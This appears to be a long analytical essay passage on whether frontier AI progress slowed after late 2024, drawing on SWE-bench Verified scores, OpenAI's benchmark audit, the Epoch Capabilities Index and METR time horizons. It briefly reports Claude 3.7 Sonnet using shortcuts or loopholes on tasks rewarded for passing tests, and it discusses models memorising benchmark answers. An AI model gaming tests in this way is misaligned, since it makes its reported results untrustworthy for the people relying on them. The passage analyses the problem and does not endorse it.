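Sam Altman's private view of Google's progress is useful evidence because, as the head of a rival, he didn't share Google's motive to promote Gemini. *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (Palazzolo, 2025), published in The Information on 20 November 2025, reported that Altman had warned OpenAI's staff in a memo the month before that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds". He also wrote that OpenAI had work to do but was "catching up fast". OpenAI declined to comment. Fortune wrote on 2 December that Altman had sent the memo the previous week, but that can't be right, because Palazzolo had quoted it on 20 November.

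The memo predates Gemini 3's launch, so Altman was not repeating Vinyals's post, but his information was still secondhand. According to Palazzolo, OpenAI's researchers had heard of a new Google model that seemed to have leapfrogged theirs in how it was developed. That wording suggests better methods more than a bigger training run, though it is a reporter's description of a rumour.

Altman may not have singled out pretraining, despite what the headlines implied. eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* quotes him as writing that Google had done excellent work "in every aspect". The Decoder reports that he praised Google's pretraining especially, but "pretraining" appears only in the reporters' paraphrase, as "plateaued" did in the Reuters story about Sutskever. Altman also had a reason to play up the threat, since he was urging his researchers to stay focused under pressure.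 Still, chief executives rarely tell their own staff that a competitor is ahead unless they believe it.

The Decoder, relaying The Information, wrote that some optimisations stopped working as OpenAI scaled up GPT-5 during development. Developers usually test a change on small models and keep it if it helps. If the benefit disappears at larger sizes, the small tests no longer predict the large model's performance, and that model disappoints even though the scaling law still holds for a good training recipe. This report makes technical trouble a more likely reason for GPT-5's modest size than GPT-4.5's results alone suggested, although cost alone would still be enough to explain it.

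OpenAI's reported response is also consistent with a fixable fault. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat specifically to correct bugs in its pretraining, which would make little sense if the company were convinced that pretraining had reached its limit.

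## Claude 4 and 4.5: coding gains without disclosed training compute

Google at least described its pretraining changes in words. Anthropic has disclosed even less about its Claude models. But it is a good test of the slowdown claim because it was one of the three companies in Bloomberg's November 2024 story. A year later, its newest model had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that most leading developers were reporting.

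### The missing Claude 3.5 Opus

Opus is Anthropic's largest Claude model, and Sonnet is the mid-sized one. The company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and then updated the other models but not Opus. By October, NDTV reports, observers had noticed that Anthropic had removed its promise of Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year" from its website. A spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision to show only available models. Amodei said in November that Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he would not commit to a date.

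The next Opus model was Opus 4, released in May 2025. heise online's *AI long-distance runner* noted that Anthropic had updated its other models in the meantime. Some people had speculated that Anthropic kept 3.5 Opus in-house and used it to generate training data for 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reported that Amodei rejected this, and he wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

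His denial covers only 3.5 Sonnet, so Anthropic could still have used the large model to help train later ones. The outcome fits Bloomberg's account of a better model that offered poor value per dollar.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that fixes the bug. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

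Many of the original problems were vague or had faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the problems are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers thought an experienced engineer could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A high score therefore means that a model can fix well-described bugs in familiar Python code, which is useful but narrower than software engineering.

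A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and edit files. Towards AI gave OpenAI's o3-mini 49.3%, while OpenAI reported 61.0%. Scores from different developers are therefore hard to compare, and even one developer's scores need careful interpretation.

### Anthropic's scores, prices and test conditions

Most of the table comes from Anthropic's launch posts. The Opus 4.5 post shows the score only in a chart, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* reports it as 80.9%. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

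| Model | Release | Price | One attempt | Best of several attempts | Conditions for the one-attempt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 3 / 15 | 49.0% | – | Two tools |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3 / 15 | 62.3% | 70.3% | Three tools, no extended thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 3 / 15 | 72.7% | 80.2% | Two tools, no extended thinking |
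| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 / 75 | 72.5% | 79.4% | Two tools, no extended thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 3 / 15 | 77.2% | 82.0% | Two tools, up to 200,000 thinking tokens, average of 10 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5 / 25 | 80.9% | – | No thinking budget, average of 5 trials |

For the "best of several" scores, Anthropic ran the model on each problem several times in parallel, discarded attempts that broke the project's visible tests, and used another model to choose among the rest. This added about 5 to 8 points. Anthropic advertised 3.7 Sonnet with the higher figure, 70.3%, in *The best AI for developers*. Comparing that with Opus 4's one-attempt score of 72.5% shows a gain of 2 points, but the one-attempt scores rose by 10.

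Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic tested 3.7 Sonnet on only 489 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Awesome Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives a score of 63.7% on that subset, which falls to 62.3% if the 11 missing problems count as failures. For Claude 4, Anthropic used all 500 problems and dropped a planning tool it had given 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Introducing Claude 4* (2025).

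Some of Sonnet 4.5's 4.5-point gain over Sonnet 4 may come from longer thinking and better instructions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes an added instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests before attempting the fix. Anthropic also wrote that it used "no test-time compute", by which it meant a single attempt, but 200,000 tokens of thinking is itself a large amount of test-time compute.

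Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 make a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* lists SWE-bench Verified as one of two benchmarks run without the 64,000-token thinking budget used for the others. Aigazine's *Anthropic's Opus 4.5 achieves 80.6% on coding benchmarks*, a secondhand source, reports nearly the same score with that budget. If these reports are right, Opus gained 8.4 points in six months without longer reasoning.

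Developers can report much higher scores for their models than outside evaluators do. Brand and Denain measured DeepSeek's R1-0528 model at 33%, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Part of Anthropic's lead over its competitors could therefore reflect how well its scaffold suited its own models.

### OpenAI's audit of the test

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

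The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one fix in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had to include a function called get_annotation. That name was not in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 26 cases, the tests checked for things outside the report. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

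The audited problems were the hard ones, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 problems known to be faulty are 16.4% of the 500, and OpenAI didn't check 362 of the 500. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% in June 2025, after examining 40 problems that the best systems of the time could not solve.

If no model could pass a faulty test, the maximum score would be 83.6%. Later models have scored well above that. hugobowne's *SWE-bench* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have guessed what the tests required, or its training data may have included the answers.

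OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the later version of Django that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that the human programmer had deleted.

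This shows that Opus 4.5 had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't say how many. OpenAI also had a motive to discredit a test that Anthropic was leading. Its case is still credible, because it first reported contamination in its own models and published examples that others can check.

### How much of the 2025 trend survives

Contamination by itself doesn't create an upward trend. The bug reports were public before Anthropic trained any of these models, so the 2024 version of Claude could have memorised some of them too. For contamination to explain the rise, later models would have to have memorised more, either because the fixes appeared more often in their training data or because developers trained them on collections of similar problems.

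If Opus 4.5 solved 31 problems from memory, the number of suspicious solutions OpenAI found for GPT-5.2, then removing them would lower its score by 6.2 points to 74.7%. Assuming Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none from memory, about 26 of the 32 points that Claude gained after October 2024 would remain. The real gain could be smaller, because memory may also have helped with ordinary problems, or larger, because the faulty tests also rejected some correct solutions. The broad upward trend is probably real, but differences of a few points near 80% mean very little.

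Other coding tests agree with the direction, though few of them cover the whole period:

- SWE-bench Pro uses harder problems that often involve several files. OpenAI recommends it because its audit found much less contamination there. Aigazine gives Opus 4.5 51.6%, and hugobowne lists its 2026 successors, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, at 53.4% and 77.8%. The test therefore shows that models still had a lot to learn at the end of 2025 and that they kept learning, but it gives no score for the Claude models of 2024.
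- On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, Artificial Analysis measured Opus 4.5 at 44%, the best of the models it had tested, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. This is an independent result, but it is a ranking at one moment.
- Anthropic gives job applicants in performance engineering a two-hour take-home exam. Opus 4.5 beat every human candidate within the time limit, using several parallel attempts. The exam is less likely than a public GitHub issue to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't inspect it either.

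Measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete cover more of the period and are a better check on the trend. They differ from claims about running time, since a slow or wasteful model can also run for a long time. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported Anthropic's claim that the model could work alone for 30 hours, compared with seven for Opus 4.

### Pretraining scale and coding practice

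Anthropic has made only two useful public statements about the cost of training these models. Amodei called 3.5 Sonnet a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's" to train. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, had counted 3.7 Sonnet among a new generation of models trained with far more compute. Anthropic then told him that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, and he corrected his One Useful Thing post, *A new generation of AIs*. His mistake shows how easily people infer large training compute from strong performance.

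The two models apparently cost similar amounts, yet Claude's score rose from 49% to 62%, so most of the gain must have come from something other than a much larger training run. "A few tens" is vague enough to allow for a doubling in cost, but a doubling would explain little of the gain.

Reinforcement learning on practical coding is the most likely source of the coding gains. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it had "optimized somewhat less" for competition problems and focused on tasks that businesses give to language models. Towards AI interpreted this as reinforcement learning on real-world code. Three months later, Anthropic reported that the Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. Models rewarded for passing tests tend to pick up such habits, so 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts are consistent with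 this kind of training, but Anthropic did not say what caused them.

A comparison with GPT-4.5, which was weak at coding, also suggests that Anthropic trained Opus 4 specifically for coding, whether through reinforcement learning or more code in pretraining. Without extended thinking, Opus 4 scored 74.9% on GPQA, only 3.5 points above GPT-4.5, but it scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified against GPT-4.5's 38.0%. A larger pretraining run would be expected to help with both, rather than mainly with coding.

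There is no comparable statement about the later models. Anthropic told Mollick that future models would be "much bigger". This might describe Opus 4, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK* lists that model's architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

### The Opus 4.5 price cut

Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. The threefold cut could mean that Opus 4.5 is a smaller model, since each token costs less to generate when a model has fewer active parameters. Opus 4.5 scored about the same as the mid-sized 3.7 Sonnet on Li's trivia test, which fits this explanation.

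But Anthropic could have cut the price of an equally large model. It might have had faster chips or more efficient software, or accepted a lower margin in a month when OpenAI and Google also released new flagships. Its prices seem to follow product tier more closely than model size. Sonnet cost $3 and $15 from June 2024 through Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic replaced the model several times, and Opus 4 cost the same as the Opus before it.

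Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 at high effort beat Sonnet 4.5 while writing 48% fewer tokens. Even though each output token was priced two thirds higher, output cost about 13% less per problem. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer tokens, which cut the output cost by 60%. These figures leave out input tokens, which can make up much of the bill in coding work. On output cost alone, buyers got better coding for less money, the opposite of what they got from GPT-4.5 nine months earlier.

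### Coding progress against the forecast

Progress in coding continued after November 2024. Whether it slowed is harder to establish, because OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified only in August 2024, and Claude's record includes only one interval before the forecast. In the four months between the original 3.5 Sonnet and its October update, Claude's score rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, or 3.9 points a month. It then rose 2.5 points a month until Opus 4.5. Points become harder to gain near the top of any test, so the odds of solving a problem are a fairer measure. Those odds doubled in a little over four months before the forecast and about every six months after it.

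Both measures suggest a somewhat slower pace, but one update to one model is a poor baseline, and faulty tests held down the later scores. Progress in coding therefore does not appear to have slowed sharply. A slowdown was also least likely in coding, because programs can check the answers automatically and Anthropic had evidently made it a priority.

Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together in May 2025, is the closest thing to a test of the plateau claim. Opus 4 cost five times as much and was presumably larger, but Sonnet 4 matched it on SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA without extended thinking, Opus 4 led by 4.9 points. Epoch AI's speculative estimates give Opus 4 three times Sonnet 4's training compute, for which Epoch's GPQA trend would predict a 5.7-point lead. The GPQA result is therefore about what ordinary scaling would produce, while the coding result taken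 alone looks like a plateau.

Neither result is strong evidence. Anthropic may have done more reinforcement learning on the smaller model, which is cheaper and quicker to train, and nobody outside the company knows how much larger Opus 4 was. Equal coding scores would be unsurprising if it was only slightly larger, but seriously disappointing if it was ten times larger.

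## Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The slowdown claim was about AI progress as a whole, and coding was the field where a slowdown was least likely. A broader test needs scores that cover many skills and go back well before November 2024, which single benchmarks rarely provide. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. By the time GPT-5 came out, models were close to the maximum score on the tests where GPT-3 could score at all. According to Epoch AI, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval.

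### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round saturation by linking many benchmarks on one scale. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a table of published and in-house scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so the index has no built-in assumption that newer or larger models are better.

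The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that took different sets of tests. If a 2023 model took tests A and B, and a 2025 model took tests B and C, their scores on B connect the two. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

Only differences in ECI have meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The effect of a one-point gain on the expected score depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

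Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. Google's models are among those the index ranks, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes ECI as an independent product, and its code is public.

Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which changes old scores slightly. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one. The figures below come from the 1 September 2026 edition unless otherwise stated.

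### The rate before and after the forecast

The simplest test follows the frontier, meaning the highest ECI of any model released so far.

| Period | Rise in the frontier | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 130.0 to 142.7 | 25.7 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 142.7 to 155.1 | 12.6 |

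Progress in 2025 was four times as fast as in the first period and half as fast as in the second, but neither period is a fair baseline. The first starts just after GPT-4 had moved far ahead of every other model, a lead it kept for 352 days. The second lasts only six months and includes the arrival of reasoning models.

A better baseline is the whole period from GPT-4 to the first press report, on 9 November 2024. The best model on that date was o1-mini, at 136.6, so the frontier had risen by 6.3 points a year since GPT-4. Over the next 13 months it rose by 17 points a year. A third of that rise came from o1, which OpenAI had already previewed in September, but the rate without o1 is still 12.6 points a year, as shown in the table, or twice the earlier rate.

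The result most favourable to the sceptics comes from counting o3 from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, instead of April 2025, when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI's table gives the earlier date as the publication date. On that dating, the frontier stood at 147.1 before 2025 began and rose by only 8.2 points a year afterwards, which is still no slower than before the forecast. Giansiracusa and Lovely, who expected models to keep improving but more slowly, were wrong by this measure.

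Epoch AI's own trends depend less on the choice of end points because it fits lines through all the record-setting models. Using data to December 2025, it found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. The earlier rate is higher than the 6.3 calculated above because Epoch AI's analysis starts in December 2021 and includes the rapid gains that led up to GPT-4. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

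In September 2026, Epoch AI split the models by type instead. The frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. By either analysis, progress was already accelerating when the press reported disappointment inside the laboratories. Those reports are compatible with the acceleration, because the insiders were describing large models without long reasoning. The best non-reasoning score still rose by 3.3 points in the four months between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5.

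A faster rate could be an artefact of more frequent releases, or of the curve an analyst chooses to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for both. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. It repeated this with the data arranged in four ways, one of which removes the effect of release frequency. ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed acceleration. Two separate straight lines fitted them best, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

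The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in pace. But the three measures that showed acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less, or not at all.

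In a December 2025 review, Epoch AI itself warned that the exceptional growth of the previous two years "could soon slow down" because of limits on how fast laboratories could expand reinforcement learning. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the frontier to 162.5, a gain of 15 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September. The warning had no date and may yet prove right, but the slowdown had not arrived nine months later.

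### Which models set the records

Seven models set a new record on the index in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, o3 in April, o3-pro in June, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5 Pro in October, Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Five are from OpenAI and two from Google. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, so some of the gains are tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score.

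The models with the largest known training runs set no ECI records in 2025. GPT-4.5 (137.6) and Grok 3 (139.1) both scored below o1, which was already available, and Grok 4 (146.9) fell just short of o3-pro. No Claude model set a record in 2025 either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, but its ECI of 150.0 was 3 points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier.

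The next table compares ECI with estimated training compute. Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's, but the one for GPT-4.5 is the rough tenfold guess used earlier. Epoch AI now has an estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. The estimate fits the view that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
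| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137.1 | 134.0–138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2 × 10^26 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 136.4–140.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | 143.6–147.5 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |

Across companies, training compute had almost no relation to ECI in 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's reasoning version of K2, scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the training compute. The rise in the frontier is therefore good evidence against the slowdown claim. It is little help in judging the plateau claim, because the companies that raised the frontier either used modest training runs or did not disclose their size.

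The better evidence on scale again comes from comparing OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 scored 8.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is more than a year's progress at the trend rate for non-reasoning models, and was 2 points above their trend line. This agrees with GPT-4.5's results on GPQA and SimpleQA. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of smaller and cheaper models, scored only 1.8 points below GPT-4.5, so Google had achieved most of the same improvement without a model of that size.

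GPT-4.5's status as the last non-reasoning model to set a record also depends on how Epoch AI classifies and dates models. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and it dates Grok 3 to April 2025, when xAI opened it to developers. But xAI launched Grok 3 in February, ten days before GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI scored the version that answers without long reasoning, Grok 3 was both earlier and better than GPT-4.5 as a non-reasoning model. The trend for non-reasoning models would then end with Grok 3, at a slightly higher score and a training run of more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

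### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

People disappointed by GPT-5 usually compared it with the leap GPT-4 had made. Epoch AI made the same comparison using benchmark scores and concluded that both models were major leaps over their predecessors. No test was both hard enough for GPT-5 and easy enough for GPT-3, so for each step Epoch AI chose tests that were widely cited at the time and that the older model had struggled with.

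If tests are chosen because the older model failed them, a newer model that passes them will always show a large gain. This method can therefore confirm that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but it is weak evidence that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI calls the method naive and acknowledges that the choice of tests is subjective. METR's time horizon does not depend on such a choice. It grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the monthly pace was about the same.

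Epoch AI had GPQA scores only for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it treated the gain measured from that version as a loose lower bound. This is correct only if the June version was at least as good as the March version. On ECI, the June version scored 121.9, about 4 points below the March version. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise, but the gain could be slightly overstated.

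ECI allows a rough version of the same comparison. In the edition that includes models from before 2023, InstructGPT scores 104.6, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the gains are 21 and 24 points. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI post-trained to follow instructions. The interval for its score runs from 80 to 112, so the first gain could easily have been the larger one.

GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4, if Epoch AI's speculative figure is right. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore doesn't test the smaller-step claim.

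The index also supports Epoch AI's explanation that GPT-5 disappointed people because releases had become more frequent. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, but since then the median record-holder has kept its lead for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises less than 2 points in that time. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which paying customers already had.

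### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath have questions hard enough that models had plenty of room to improve in 2025. Both appeared around the time of the forecast, so they lack a long record from before it and can only show whether progress faded afterwards.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 18.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 25.4% for Grok 4 in July and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%; the previous best was 55.5%. The best score rose by about 2.4 points a month between the two Gemini models and 2.3 points a month after that. The testers differ, so the two rates are this close partly by luck, but there is no sign of levelling off.

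FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, has three ordinary tiers and a much harder Tier 4. Small models still did badly on the benchmark in August 2025, when GPT-5 mini scored 19% at medium effort and GPT-5 nano scored 8%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. That June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

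The June results come from a corrected set of problems, since Epoch AI's audit had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath. The corrections account for little of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had been out for about 14 months.

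### Reasons to distrust the scores

The end of FrontierMath also illustrates a problem for ECI. If most benchmarks in the index saturate, the best models' scores depend on the few that have not, and those scores become less certain. In a mid-2026 edition, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 158 to 170, and the interval for GPT-4o from 127 to 133. The problem affects the scores of 2025's models less, because many tests still separated them.

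Developers can also train towards the tests, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Epoch AI accepts that its index overrates some models as a result, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. The table may therefore overstate how well DeepSeek-V3 and the Kimi K2 models compare with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Developers may also publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

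Training towards tests would have to be very widespread to hide a slowdown. The frontier rose by 12.4 points from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with about 6 at the pace before the forecast. If the true pace had stayed the same, GPT-5.2 Pro's score would have to be inflated by about 6 points more than o1's. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that much inflation would turn a true score of 20% into a reported 48%, and most of the index would need comparable inflation. Leaked answers are unlikely to inflate scores that much on dozens of tests. Heavy practice on the same kinds of problem could explain some of the inflation, but it also gives models real skill at those problems.

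Higher spending per answer is a more serious objection. ECI ignores cost, and three of the seven records in 2025 belong to "Pro" versions, which use more test-time compute on each question. Without them, the ordinary GPT-5.2 would have set the frontier in December 2025 at 153.3, and the year's rate would fall from 12.6 to 10.8 points. Excluding the Pro versions removes only part of the effect of higher spending, since the ordinary GPT-5.2 also reasons at length and Epoch AI tested it at its highest effort setting.

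The Decoder reports that one run of Humanity's Last Exam with Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,174, or 87 cents for each of its 2,500 questions. That was about 10% more than the most expensive run with an earlier Opus model, which cost $1,974, and Fable 5 scored over 7 points higher than Opus 4.8. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Customers using frontier models may pay more for each answer while everyone else pays less for the performance that frontier models offered a year or two earlier.

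The index is weakest as a measure of usefulness. It can include only tests scored between 0 and 1, which rules out rankings based on people's preferences, such as Chatbot Arena. Most of the remaining tests have short, checkable answers, and as Sutskever argued, a model can do well on them and still be unreliable in a long piece of work.

Scores on practical tasks can also change much less than exam scores. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, rates models by comparing their work in pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,932 on it against 1,890 for Opus 4.8. If the benchmark uses the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time.

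## Time horizons: how long a task models can finish

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time, unlike a benchmark score or an index. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The series goes back to 2019, so it can help show whether progress slowed after the November 2024 reports.

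### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains METR's method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

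METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, so that one very slow attempt has less influence. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

Each model then attempts every task about eight times, with tools such as a command line. METR fits a curve to its success rates:

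probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If h is 100 minutes and β is 0.86, the model should succeed at half of 100-minute tasks, 80% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of 500-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

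METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, and the fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR announced this doubling time as "seven months" in March 2025.

### The 2025 measurements

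In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks | 95% interval, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
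| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out exactly nine months (273 days) after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its time horizon was 5.3 times as long. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Had the horizon doubled every seven months, Opus 4.5 would have reached only about 150 minutes, which is below the lower bound of its interval.

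To score the slowdown claim, this rate needs a baseline from before 2025. The result depends on where the baseline starts:

| Period | Horizon, minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 to 60 | 174 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 | 113 days |

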